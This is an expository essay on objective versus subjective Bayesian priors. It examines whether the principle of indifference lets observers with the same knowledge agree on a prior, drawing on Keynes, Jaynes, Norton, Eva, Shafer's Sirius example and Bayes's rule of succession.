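# Objective priors and the principle of indifference: can independent observers with the same knowledge agree on a prior?

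## The question and the argument for agreement

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Bayesians express each degree of belief, or credence, as a probability between 0 and 1. They start with a prior, the credences held before considering a given body of evidence, and apply Bayes' rule to get a posterior, the credences held afterwards. The rule comes from a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes. It does not specify the prior, and statisticians and philosophers still disagree about where the prior should come from.

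The principle of indifference, an old rule for choosing a prior, gives possibilities equal credence when there is no reason to favor one over another. Objective Bayesians hope that this principle, or an improved successor, lets a person's information determine their prior completely or almost completely. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, meaning any that obeys the laws of probability, and expect reasonable people to differ. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether two observers who know the same things and accept the same rule, but cannot confer, must arrive at the same prior.

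### One piece of evidence, two conclusions

The American statistician Leonard J. Savage put Bayes's rule into words in a 1959 lecture, which opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. That last quantity, compared across hypotheses, is the likelihood. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule reads:

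P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a historian finds an unsigned letter and wonders whether a certain merchant wrote it. The letter contains an odd spelling that appears in 8 out of 10 of the merchant's signed letters and in 2 out of 10 letters by other people in the town. The historian begins with a credence of 1/2 that the merchant is the author. The probability of finding the spelling is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the posterior is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A colleague begins with a credence of 1/10. For the colleague, the probability of the spelling is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the posterior is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Both scholars read the letter correctly, agreed on the likelihoods and calculated correctly, but the historian now believes that the merchant probably wrote the letter and the colleague believes that he probably did not.

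Savage thought this division of labour typical. Everyone concerned with an experiment may agree on the likelihood, so he "cautiously" called it objective, though he added that likelihoods are really opinions too. The prior, by contrast, is usually "conspicuously personal and vague". On his view, people can learn from data how to modify their opinions, but not which opinions they should have held to begin with.

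### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is easiest to accept in a case like the die in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The die is a cube whose six faces look symmetric, and one knows nothing else about it. Most people would assign a credence of 1/6 to its landing on 6. Subjective Bayesians say that one *may* do so, while objective Bayesians say that one *ought* to.

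Even here the answer depends on more than ignorance. "Six" and "not six" are also two alternatives of which exactly one will be true, and equal credence in each would give six a probability of 1/2. A set of alternatives of which exactly one is true is called a partition, and the principle yields probabilities only once somebody has chosen one. With a die the choice is easy because the shape of the cube singles out the six faces, but other problems have no comparable feature to guide it.

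Jacob Bernoulli argued in *Ars conjectandi* (1713) that each ball in an urn of known contents is equally likely to come out, since there is no reason why one should emerge more readily than another. Pierre-Simon Laplace went further and used this idea to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, where cases are equally possible if we are equally uncertain about them. His definition relied on a symmetry in a person's uncertainty, whereas Bernoulli had relied on a symmetry in the urn. According to the short history *The Principle of Indifference*, Laplace reasoned in this way as early as 1776 but never stated the idea as a separate principle. Johannes von Kries did that in 1886 and named it the principle of insufficient reason.

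The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its modern name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) because he found the older one "clumsy and unsatisfactory". On the next page he warned that the rule, as it stands, may lead to contradictory conclusions. The principle has been hard to state precisely ever since. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) holds that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous formulation of the principle and uses it only as a heuristic. He tries to provide a rigorous formulation through a formal inductive logic.

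### The agreement argument

The case for saying that the two observers must agree is short.

1. Both observers have the same information.
2. Both recognise the same principle for turning information into a prior.
3. That principle, applied to that information, yields exactly one prior.
4. Therefore their priors are equal.

The argument is valid, and it means that observers with the same knowledge need not confer to agree, just as two pupils who add the same column of figures need not compare notes. By the same reasoning, according to *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026), a work on the foundations of quantum theory, objective Bayesians can assign different probabilities only if they have seen different data.

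*QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025), which concerns an interpretation of quantum mechanics that treats probabilities as personal credences, contains an exchange about the first premise. One side holds that everything an agent knows and remembers, down to her own name, should determine a single assignment of probabilities. The other replies that no agent ever has such a complete stock of beliefs, and that the assignment is not unique even for one agent. A simpler problem is that no two people have the same information if it includes their own names. The premise has to mean the same *relevant* information, so the observers must also agree about what is relevant.

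The third premise is the crucial one. It is a claim about a rule, so it can be false however sensible the observers are. It fails in a current statistical problem even though everyone involved treats the possibilities equally. Researchers who look for the genes behind a disease compare models, each of which is a list of the genes that matter. One way to treat the models equally is to give every list the same prior. Harold Jeffreys, the British geophysicist who did most to revive objective Bayesian methods in the twentieth century, recommended giving every possible list length the same prior and dividing it equally among the lists of that length. With only two genes, A and B, there are four lists. Equal treatment of lists gives each 1/4. Jeffreys's rule gives 1/3 to the empty list, 1/6 to A alone, 1/6 to B alone and 1/3 to the list with both.

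With thousands of genes, this difference outweighs the data. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, describe a study of 4,088 genes in which Jeffreys's prior gave only one gene a high posterior probability of mattering (0.97) and put 97% of the genes below 0.005. With the same data, giving every list of genes equal prior probability left most genes near 0.5. Berger and colleagues accept that one can call both priors objective, but they recommend neither. They compared eight candidates to find one objective prior for general use, reached no definitive conclusion, and advised analysts to choose according to how severely they want to penalise long lists.

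One can always make the third premise true by writing the choice of partition into the principle, for example as "be indifferent between lists", so that the rule yields one prior. But the second premise then becomes much less obvious, because it requires two strangers to share a much more specific rule than "treat alike what you cannot tell apart".

### Jaynes's demand and Savage's refusal

Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that the most elementary requirement of consistency is that people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior. He allowed that a prior is subjective in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge and no experiment can measure it, but he thought it should be objective in the sense that it does not depend on the personality of its user.

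Jaynes then restated the demand as a "basic desideratum": two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior. He thought it psychologically impossible to quarrel with this. But this version compares two problems, whereas the earlier one compared two people, so two analysts can both satisfy it and still disagree every time. One might always spread credence evenly over lists of genes, and the other always evenly over lengths. To agree, they need a particular rule that both have reason to adopt, so Jaynes spent most of the paper constructing rules. These apply only to "testable" information, meaning information for which a definite procedure settles whether any proposed prior agrees with it. He knew no way, for example, to derive a prior from the information that someone called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100.

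His target was Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) distinguished "necessary" views, on which probability measures how far one set of propositions confirms another as a matter of logic, from his own "personalistic" view, on which it measures a particular individual's confidence. Its holders require the individual to be reasonable, but they do not deny that two reasonable individuals with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition.

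Jaynes took this as a proclamation that people are free to be inconsistent. Savage's passage on agreement is much milder. He called agreement "certainly worth looking for", said he believed it did not correspond even roughly with reality, and conceded that he had no strong argument for his pessimism. He did insist that, until someone shows otherwise, we must be prepared to find that reasoning cannot bring about complete agreement. Five years later, in the lecture in Savage and colleagues, he was firmer. He rejected the idea that sound reasoning must take everyone from the same evidence to "one and only one right conclusion", and he described knowing "nothing" as a state that is really impossible to define.

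Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Jaynes's demand describes what a satisfactory theory of priors would do, but it is not evidence that such a theory exists. Savage's caution is no longer warranted for a class of problems once someone finds a rule that clearly fits it and gives a single answer. Nobody has yet found such a rule for statistics as a whole, and Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, finds no general consensus about which default priors, if any, are right.

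### Other ways to agree

Observers can end up with matching credences even if the argument for agreement fails, so an observed match is weak evidence for it. Their shared information may have determined the prior, as objective Bayesians hope. But they may instead have adopted a convention, as Jeffreys came to recommend when he compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement. A convention can serve a scientific community well because its members can meet and publish their decision. Two observers who cannot confer can share a convention only if they each learned the same one through similar schooling.

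Later data may also outweigh the difference between priors. In a work published with colleagues, Savage says that whatever objectivity we have in practice comes from the tendency of diverse opinions to converge under the weight of evidence. Observers whose opinions converge this way share a posterior after a great deal of shared evidence, but their priors may have been as far apart as those of the two historians.

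### Densities and changes of description

For a die or a list of genes, the principle requires only a partition. But many unknowns, such as a length or a rate, can take any value in a continuous range, and an ordinary spread of credence over that range gives every exact value a probability of zero. Statisticians then use a probability density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability that the unknown lies in that interval, and they represent equal credence with a flat curve.

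The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long, with nothing else known about it. A flat density over the side has height 1/3, so the probability that the side is shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. The area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, so a flat density over the area has height 1/15. A side shorter than 2 centimetres means an area below 4 square centimetres, which has probability 3/15, or 1/5. The same event therefore gets a different probability depending on whether the density is flat over the side or the area.

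The rule for changing variables shows where the difference comes in. If *s* is the side and *a* = *s*² is the area, the density over the area is

p(*a*) = p(*s*) × |d*s*/d*a*|

The extra factor is needed because a small step in the side corresponds to a step 2*s* times as wide in the area, which spreads the same probability over a wider interval and lowers the density. The flat density of 1/3 over the side becomes 1/(6√*a*) over the area, which falls from 1/6 at the small end to 1/24 at the large end. This density again gives a probability of 1/3 that the area is below 4. The rule therefore converts a prior from one description of the unknown to another without changing any probability, but it doesn't determine which description, or parametrisation, should get the flat density.

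Some densities avoid this problem, such as one over the side proportional to 1/*s*. The rule then gives a density over the area proportional to 1/*a*, which has the same form, and the probability of a side shorter than 2 is 1/2 in both descriptions. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, report that Jeffreys defended his prior for an unknown standard deviation, a measure of spread, chiefly by this property. Without the limits of 1 and 4, however, the total under the curve 1/*s* is infinite, as it is for a flat curve over an unbounded range. Such a curve is called an improper prior because it is not a true probability distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) allows the use of improper priors if one checks that the posterior has a finite total.

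With these tools we can ask, in any case where two observers are supposed to agree, what they must share beyond the facts. For the die they need to share very little, since anyone who can see the cube can see its six faces. For the genes they must both count lists or both count lengths. For the square they must both start from the side, both start from the area, or both require a prior that keeps its form when they convert between the two. The argument for agreement succeeds if the information itself gives them reason to make the same choice. If the choice comes from habit or from the language in which they learned to describe squares, observers with different habits will start from different priors, even though neither has overlooked a fact.

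## Life around Sirius and the problem of the partition

The two ways of counting lists of genes led to different priors even though each treated the possibilities equally. The same problem arises in a simpler example, which Kass and Wasserman take from a 1976 book by the statistician Glenn Shafer. Someone who knows nothing about the surroundings of the star Sirius wonders whether life orbits it. They have no reason to favour either answer, so the principle of indifference gives each a credence of 1/2.

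The same person could also sort the possibilities into three: there is life around Sirius, there are planets but no life, or there are no planets. Exactly one of these is true, and she has no reason to favour any of them, so she gives each a credence of 1/3. Her credence in life has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although she has learned nothing about Sirius. She could even reach 1/4 by first giving a credence of 1/2 to Sirius having planets, then dividing that half equally between planets with life and planets without it.

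Two observers who cannot confer may divide the possibilities differently. If one thinks only of life and its absence, while the other also thinks of planets, they will hold different priors for the same proposition, even though neither has misapplied the rule.

### Why equal shares cannot survive every subdivision

A partition refines another if it results from splitting one or more of the other's alternatives. Suppose a partition has *n* ≥ 2 alternatives, each with credence 1/*n*, and we split one of them into *k* ≥ 2 parts. There are now *n* + *k* − 1 alternatives, so equal shares give each of them 1/(*n* + *k* − 1). The credence in each unsplit alternative falls from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* + *k* − 1), although it is still the same proposition. In Shafer's example, *n* and *k* are both 2, and the credence in life falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

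Suppose *n* alternatives are split into *K* parts in all, with *k*₁ parts in the first, *k*₂ in the second, and so on. If every part gets the same probability, the first alternative gets *k*₁/*K*. The alternatives all have probability 1/*n* only when each has the same number of parts. For example, dividing both "life" and "no life" according to whether Sirius has a belt of comets would leave the probability of life at 1/2.

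Uneven subdivisions can give life almost any credence. Suppose an observer leaves "life" whole and divides "no life" into ten alternatives by the number of planets, one for each number from zero to eight and one for nine or more. Life then gets a credence of 1/11. Another observer leaves "no life" whole and divides "life" into ten alternatives by the number of inhabited planets, which gives life 10/11. If there are *a* kinds of life and *b* kinds of lifelessness, life gets *a*/(*a* + *b*), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1 for suitable *a* and *b*.

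Kass and Wasserman point out that this is the finite version of the problem with the square, where a flat density over the side was not flat over the area. In both cases a map connects two descriptions, and an even spread over one becomes uneven over the other. Squaring sends each side to an area, and the map for Sirius sends both "planets but no life" and "no planets" to "no life". The maximum entropy rule, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known, also gives equal shares when there is nothing to fit, so its answers too depend on how finely the alternatives are divided.

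### Keynes and the unseen book

Keynes gave a similar example in *A Treatise on Probability*. If one has no evidence about a book's colour, the principle gives "this book is red" a credence of 1/2, because the book is either red or not. By the same reasoning, "this book is black" and "this book is blue" each get 1/2. The three credences add up to 3/2, although at most one of the statements can be true.

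A defender of the principle might reply that anyone who knows that a book cannot be wholly red and wholly black already has relevant evidence. Keynes answered that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. If even that disqualifies an observer, the principle applies only to people who know nothing about either the subject or the property attributed to it, and it has no practical use. He added that if "this thing is red" and "this thing is a red book" both get probability 1/2 for lack of evidence, then a red thing is certain to be a book.

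Keynes criticized William Stanley Jevons, the Victorian economist and logician, for assigning a probability of 1/2 to the proposition that "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". He objected that Jevons did not know what the subject of this sentence meant, and wondered whether Jevons would as readily have assigned 1/2 to the proposition that such a coefficient is a perfect cube.

Keynes wanted to repair the principle, and he began by examining what it means to have "no reason" to prefer one alternative. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we know that the balls differ in color but judge that the difference does not matter. It would matter if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we drew with a magnet. A person who claims to have no reason to prefer one alternative has therefore already judged that every known difference between the alternatives is irrelevant.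 Keynes required the relevant evidence to be symmetrical, so that whatever relevant thing we know about one alternative, we know a corresponding thing about the other. He admitted that no rule replaces the judgment of what is relevant.

His second repair is the condition of indivisibility. The principle does not apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either of them can be split into two further alternatives that

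- have the same form as the original pair,
- exclude each other, and
- are both possible on the evidence.

"This book is not red" can't be treated as a single alternative to "this book is red", because it covers "this book is black" and "this book is blue", which have the same form as "this book is red". *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of Laplace's definition of probability, makes the same point with playing cards. "Spade" and "not a spade" are not equal alternatives, because "not a spade" covers hearts, clubs and diamonds, while "spade" covers only one suit. If we take the 52 single cards as the equal alternatives, the chance of a spade is 13/52, or 1/4.

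The condition also handles a puzzle about where a man lives. Suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. He is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, which makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But by the same reasoning, he is only as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. Keynes avoids this contradiction by defining "country" so that no country can contain two others.

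Finding the indivisible alternatives sometimes requires physics. Dividing credence equally between heads and tails would give heads 1/2 even if the coin were weighted towards heads. *On the Principle of Indifference* instead divides credence equally among the possible tosses. If a machine launches a coin at one of ten speeds, with either side facing up, there are twenty possible tosses. When the coin is symmetrical, every toss that ends in heads has a counterpart, launched at the same speed with the other side up, that ends in tails, so ten tosses end in heads and ten in tails. When the coin is weighted towards heads, more than ten end in heads, so heads gets a credence above 1/2. Two observers would agree on this credence without conferring, but only if both knew how the machine works and how each toss turns out.

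### When there is no finest division

Keynes's condition rules out a credence of 1/2 for life around Sirius, because "no life" divides into "planets but no life" and "no planets". But it doesn't lead to 1/3 either. "Planets but no life" can be divided by the number of planets and then by their sizes, and "life" can be divided into kinds of life, so every list of alternatives can be divided further. Keynes accepted that the principle gives no answer in such cases. He thought these include every case in which one weighs a proposition against its negation, and many in which the unknown is a physical quantity. He could accept this more easily than most because he believed that many probabilities have no numerical value.

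Keynes did try to save one kind of continuous problem. If a point lies somewhere on a line, we can cut the line into *m* intervals of equal length, however short, and treat these as the alternatives. In his review of the book, *Mr Keynes on Probability*, Frank Ramsey (1922) objected to this device by applying it to a substance whose density is between 1 and 3. Two equal intervals make the density equally likely to be below or above 2. The specific volume, which is 1 divided by the density, is between 1/3 and 1. Two equal intervals of specific volume meet at 2/3, which corresponds to a density of 3/2, so the density is equally likely to be below or above 3/2. This contradicts the first result.

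Keynes saw that density and volume conflict in this way, and wrote that the device could not be used for them because no definite units determine which ranges are equal. Ramsey's criticism still holds against the formal condition, which contains no such exception. Ramsey proposed limiting the principle to a finite number of completely specific alternatives of one kind, such as the faces of a die. He concluded that where the number is infinite, "there is no probability".

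A. Nitsche suggested in 1892 that the limits of measurement could supply a finest division, in which the alternatives are the smallest intervals that anyone can physically distinguish. Keynes replied that we may not know how many such intervals there are. Even if we did, he said, counting them might only provide one more system of measurement, as conventional as density or volume.

Even when each observer has a finest list, the two lists may differ. Suppose that two people want to know the colour of Keynes's book. One has words for black, white, red and yellow and one word for both blue and green, as some languages do. The other has separate words for blue and green. If each gives equal credence to the colours she can name, the first gives red 1/5 and the second gives it 1/6, though neither has evidence about the book that the other lacks. Keynes thought it implausible that the number of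 names we know for the subdivisions of a country is evidence about where a man lives, and the number of colour names we know is no better evidence about a book. To agree on a prior, the two people would need to share a vocabulary as well as the facts. They might agree to use the shades they can tell apart instead, but people with different eyesight would count different numbers.

### White's defence and Smith's objection

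Many philosophers have drawn the conclusion that the principle is false. van Fraassen called this "the great failure of symmetry thinking", the place where indifference "disintegrated into paradox". The philosopher Roger White argues that critics have blamed the wrong thing. He says that two propositions are evidentially symmetric when the evidence supports neither of them more than the other. In his account the principle of indifference comes into play only afterwards, and requires equal credence in propositions that are evidentially symmetric. White's example is a square with sides of up to two feet, but his argument works equally well for Sirius:

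1. "Life" and "no life" are evidentially symmetric.
2. "Life" and "planets but no life" are evidentially symmetric.
3. Evidential symmetry is transitive: if *p* is symmetric with *q*, and *q* with *r*, then *p* is symmetric with *r*.
4. Therefore "no life" and "planets but no life" are evidentially symmetric.
5. But "no life" is true whenever "planets but no life" is true, and also if there are no planets, which the evidence leaves open. So the evidence supports "no life" more.

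Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The argument doesn't involve probabilities or use the principle of indifference, so rejecting the principle would not remove the contradiction. White concludes that at least one of the judgments of symmetry in steps 1 and 2 must be false.

White's reply would, in theory, save the argument that observers with the same knowledge can agree on a prior. If two observers divided the possibilities differently, one of them would have misjudged what the evidence supports, and observers who judged correctly would agree. But the reply doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and observers who know nothing about Sirius have no further facts to consult.

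The philosopher Martin Smith objects to step 3. When evidence supports neither of two propositions more than the other, it may support them equally, or the two levels of support may not be comparable. Equal support is transitive, but incomparability is not. Smith's example is an urn of marbles whose colours we know nothing about. The evidence doesn't favour drawing a black marble over drawing a white one, or the reverse. The same seems true of black and "white-7", one exact shade of white. Yet the evidence clearly supports "white" more than "white-7", because a white marble could be another shade. If it supported black equally with each of them, it would have to support them equally with each other. So black must be incomparable with at least one of them.

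One could object that black occupies a larger region of some objective space of colours than white-7 and so has more support. Smith answers that we have no reason to think the marbles in the urn are distributed according to the size of such regions. The philosopher Branden Fitelson attacks transitivity differently, using a row of colour samples that runs from red to blue in steps too small to see. A witness's evidence about the colour of a getaway car never favours one sample over its neighbour, but it may well favour red over blue. Smith thinks this example does little to weaken White's argument, which needs transitivity only for cases like the square. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, which examines arguments for the view that a body of evidence justifies only one credence in a proposition, also finds that White's defence of indifference fails.

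If Smith is right, the principle of indifference is in trouble whenever the evidence leaves two propositions incomparable. Equal credence in black and white, together with equal credence in black and white-7, would mean equal credence in white and white-7, and so no credence in any other shade of white. One could restrict the principle to propositions that the evidence supports equally, but then ignorance alone is not enough to apply it. We can see that the six faces of a die are alike, but nothing comparable shows that "life" and "no life" have equal support. Keynes had noticed the same weakness. He wrote that the principle would be plausible if any two probabilities were always either equal or unequal, which he denied.

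### Norton's state of complete ignorance

White keeps probabilities and gives up some judgments of symmetry, while the philosopher of science John Norton does the opposite. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), Norton treats the principle that we should not believe one thing more than another without a reason as close to a platitude. He argues that contradictions arise because we also insist that the resulting beliefs form a probability distribution.

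Norton works with degrees of belief that need not be numbers. He assumes that one can rank them, and that no proposition has a lower degree than one that implies it. He then considers a completely ignorant person who gives the same degree to all members of any partition, however fine or coarse. With Shafer's two partitions, "life" has the same degree as "no life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". In general, all contingent propositions, meaning those that are neither necessarily true nor necessarily false, have the same degree of belief, somewhere between certainty and complete disbelief.

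He also reaches the same result through a story about a secret message. The message concerns two places, "land" and "sea", and each of the sixteen logical combinations of the two has a code number. There are two code books, and each number's meaning in one book is the negation of its meaning in the other. For example, 6 means "sea" in the first book and "not sea" in the second. Someone who is completely ignorant about land and sea should not change her degree of belief in message 6 when she learns that the sender used the other book. So she must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree.

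The rest follows quickly, and Sirius can serve to show how. Write [life] for the degree of belief in life.

- Life implies planets, so [life] is no higher than [planets].
- A proposition and its negation have the same degree, so [planets] equals [no planets].
- The absence of planets implies the absence of life, so [no planets] is no higher than [no life].
- Again by negation, [no life] equals [life].

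The chain begins and ends with [life], so all four degrees are equal.

No probability distribution has this property. If "planets with life" and "planets but no life" each had probability *x*, "planets" would have probability 2*x*. If "planets" also had probability *x*, then *x* would be zero. All three alternatives in Shafer's longer partition would then have probability zero, but their probabilities must sum to 1.

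Under Norton's proposal, the two observers agree completely. However they divide the possibilities and whatever concepts they use, they give every contingent proposition the same degree. But this shared state is of little help in learning, since Norton grants that it resists Bayesian updating. He does think it is useful for reasoning about physical systems whose behaviour is not determined. He also holds that we need some knowledge to assign equal probabilities properly, because we must be able to identify the right partition. On this account, observers who agree that each face of a die has probability 1/6 share knowledge about the die.

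Shafer's theory of belief functions, his alternative to probability, allows a person to give zero belief to "life" and zero to "no life" while fully believing that one or the other is true. On the longer partition she again gives zero belief to life, so the conflict between 1/2 and 1/3 does not arise. Norton objects that a zero in this theory can mean either ignorance or disbelief, depending on how much belief the person gives to the negation. Others represent ignorance by a range of credences instead of a single one.

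### Eva's two comparative principles

In *Principles of Indifference*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva also does without numerical credences. He describes a person's state of belief using comparisons, such as being more confident in *p* than in *q* or equally confident in both, and considers two ways to restate the principle in these terms.

One version of the principle of indifference requires a person without relevant evidence to be equally confident in every member of a partition. This is in effect Norton's proposal. Eva agrees that it is consistent but rejects it because of how such a person would bet. He assumes that somebody equally confident in two propositions should not pay anything to exchange a bet on one for a bet on the other with the same payoffs. Suppose such a person holds a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if Sirius has planets but no life. For one cent she could exchange it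 for a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if there is no life, with or without planets. The new ticket wins whenever the old one does, and also if there are no planets. Because she is equally confident in the two propositions, she declines. Eva's own example concerns the size of a cube, but the bet has the same structure.

Norton sees the equality between these two propositions as a virtue of his account, while Eva thinks it is reason enough to reject the account. A defender of Norton could give up the assumption about betting and say that the person should buy the better ticket simply because it can never do worse than the other. But then equal confidence would no longer guide her choices, and it would be hard to say what equal confidence means.

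Eva's other version requires a person without relevant evidence to make no comparison between the members of a partition. She is neither more confident in life than in its absence, nor less confident, nor equally confident. To allow this, Eva gives up the usual assumption that a rational person can compare any two propositions. Like Smith, he relies on the fact that incomparability is not transitive. "Life" is incomparable with both "no life" and "planets but no life", but she can still be more confident in "no life" than in "planets but no life", in which case she will pay the cent for the better ticket.

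This version survives, and together with one modest requirement it determines a unique state of belief for a person without any evidence. The requirement is that if she is at least as confident in *p* as in *q*, she must be at least as confident that *q* is false as that *p* is false. Eva proves that this person ranks one proposition above another only if the lower one implies the higher one. To see why, suppose she is at least as confident that Sirius has planets as that it has no life, though neither claim implies the other. She must then be at least as confident that Sirius has life as that it has no planets. But "life" and "no planets" both belong to Shafer's longer partition, and she is not supposed to compare them.

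Two observers who follow this rule in complete ignorance will agree. If one has a richer vocabulary, she will rank more propositions, but their rankings of the propositions both can express will match, as long as they agree about what implies what. The person with one word for blue and green and the person with two would no longer assign different probabilities to a book being red. But neither would have a prior in the ordinary sense. They could not say how probable life around Sirius is, or even whether it is more probable than not.

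Observers whose rankings reflect only logic also cannot learn much from evidence. Eva replaces Bayes's rule with a comparative rule: after learning *e*, you rank *q* above *p* if you previously ranked "*e* and *q*" above "*e* and *p*". With purely logical rankings, this rule gives these observers nothing beyond what they could deduce. They need further comparisons, which in Eva's examples come from background knowledge. He adapts Keynes's puzzle to a stranger called Sue, who is from Ireland, France or Great Britain. We make no comparison between the countries, but we know that rugby is most popular in Ireland. Eva thinks it natural to judge "Sue is Irish and likes rugby" more plausible than "Sue is French and likes rugby". When we learn that Sue likes rugby, we therefore rank Ireland above France.

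That judgment depends on a limit on how much the countries' probabilities can differ. If we have no idea how they compare, France could be a hundred times as probable as Ireland, and then a French rugby fan would be more probable than an Irish one. Eva represents the person's comparisons with three probability distributions, and a comparison counts only if all three support it. None of them makes any country more than twice as probable as another. This substantially limits the person's ignorance, and an observer who set a looser limit might not make the same judgment about Sue.

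### Scientific judgment

Statisticians mostly have a simpler answer. Kass and Wasserman say that the partition problem is not very serious in practice, because one uses scientific judgment to choose a meaningful level of detail, even though the possibilities could always be divided further. They cite a historian's finding that Laplace assumed problems came already specified so that the outcomes were equally likely. They also mention the idea that the structure of a decision determines which partition is relevant to it.

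Norton finds it far-fetched that some feature of one description could justify being indifferent over that description alone. Even if such a feature existed, he adds, a person might be too ignorant to know about it, and the paradox would return.

The appeal to decisions raises a further problem for isolated observers. Suppose one observer must decide whether to listen for radio signals from Sirius, and cares only about whether there is life there. Another must choose instruments for a telescope, and needs to distinguish a lifeless planet from no planet at all. Each has a sensible reason for her partition, but the first has a credence of 1/2 in life and the second 1/3. The purpose of a project is not evidence about Sirius, and someone who had to make both decisions would need both credences at once.

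Judgment works better when observers have the same training and face the same kind of problem. Two geneticists might both think it natural to count genes rather than, say, chromosomes, but a stranger with the same data and a different education might not agree. Jeffreys, who came to favour settling such choices by convention, wrote in later editions of his *Theory of Probability* that "in a different world" the International Research Council would decide, but observers who cannot confer have no such body to decide for them.

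## A coin of unknown bias

Suppose two observers are about to toss a bent coin. Both know that it has a fixed probability θ of landing heads and that one toss does not affect the next. They know nothing else about θ. Neither has a reason to favour heads over tails, so both give heads on the first toss a credence of 1/2. The choice of partition causes no trouble at this stage, since both observers divide the possible outcomes into heads and tails.

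Observers who treat heads and tails alike can begin to disagree after the first toss, even if they all see the same result and apply Bayes's rule correctly. If the coin lands heads, an observer who had spread her credence evenly over the values of θ now gives heads on the second toss a credence of 2/3. An observer who had spread it evenly over the possible sequences of heads and tails stays at 1/2, and one who followed Jeffreys's general rule moves to 3/4.

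### Bayes's table

The flat prior over θ goes back to Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763). He wanted to know the chance that an event's probability lay between any two named values, given how often the event had happened and failed. He imagined a level table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to one side of the table. They then throw a second ball *n* times and count a success whenever it stops on a chosen side of the line. The position of the line determines θ, the probability of success, so the flat density over θ follows from how the table works, not from ignorance.

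After *s* successes in *n* throws, the posterior density is proportional to θ^*s* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *s*). In a note after the proof, Bayes justified applying this result to an event about which we know nothing. He argued that we have no reason to think such an event should happen any one possible number of times rather than another in a given number of trials. The table has the same property, as Ritov (2025) explains in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*. The first ball and the *n* later ones stop at *n* + 1 points, all produced in the same way, so the first ball is equally likely to take any place in the order from left to right. Each number of successes from 0 to *n* therefore has probability 1/(*n* + 1).

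Conversely, if every number of heads is equally likely for every *n*, the prior over θ must be flat. The probability of getting *n* heads in *n* tosses is the average of θ^*n* under the prior. If that average is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *n*, then all the powers of θ have the same averages as under the flat density, and on the interval from 0 to 1 these averages determine the distribution. A single value of *n* would not be enough. With *n* = 1, for example, any prior that treats heads and tails alike makes zero heads and one head equally likely.

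This argument is better than simply declaring indifference over θ. An observer who thinks in odds, θ/(1 − θ), would get a different prior by spreading her credence evenly over the odds. But the number of heads in ten tosses doesn't depend on whether an observer thinks in θ or in odds, so both observers can use Bayes's argument to reach the same prior.

Bayes was less sure of this step than of his mathematics. Richard Price, who found the essay among his friend's papers and sent it to the Royal Society, reported that Bayes first thought the rule "must be" to give equal chances to equal intervals of θ, but then worried that others might not find this postulate reasonable. Bayes therefore kept it out of the proof and put his reasons in the note. Ritov thinks that Price found Bayes overcautious. Ritov himself reads Bayes's results as holding only if whatever fixed the probability made all its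 values equally likely. But Bayes goes further in the note, saying he will "take for granted" that the rule for the table also applies to any event about whose probability nothing is known.

Price added an appendix in which a person newly brought into the world watches the sun. After the first sunset he has no idea whether he will see it again. When it returns once, the odds are 3 to 1 that its probability of returning exceeds 1/2, because a flat prior and one success give θ > 1/2 a posterior probability of 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Price didn't count the first appearance as a trial, since it only showed the observer what to ask about. An observer who did count it would have two successes. Price also warned that these results assume total ignorance of nature. Someone who has already found nature to be regular may form a much stronger expectation after one or two trials.

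### The rule of succession

Laplace used the same prior to predict the next trial. The probability that the next toss lands heads is the average of θ under the posterior:

P(heads next) = ∫ θ^(*s* + 1) (1 − θ)^(*n* − *s*) dθ / ∫ θ^*s* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *s*) dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of θ^*a* (1 − θ)^*b* is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!. The numerator is therefore (*s* + 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / (*n* + 2)! and the denominator is *s*! (*n* − *s*)! / (*n* + 1)!. After cancelling, we get the rule of succession:

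P(heads next) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Bayes's table gives the same result without calculus. After *n* throws of the second ball, lines through the first ball's stopping point and the *n* later ones would divide the table into *n* + 2 strips. If we know only the order of the points, the next throw is equally likely to land in any strip. The *s* successes divide their side of the first ball's line into *s* + 1 strips, so the probability of another success is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

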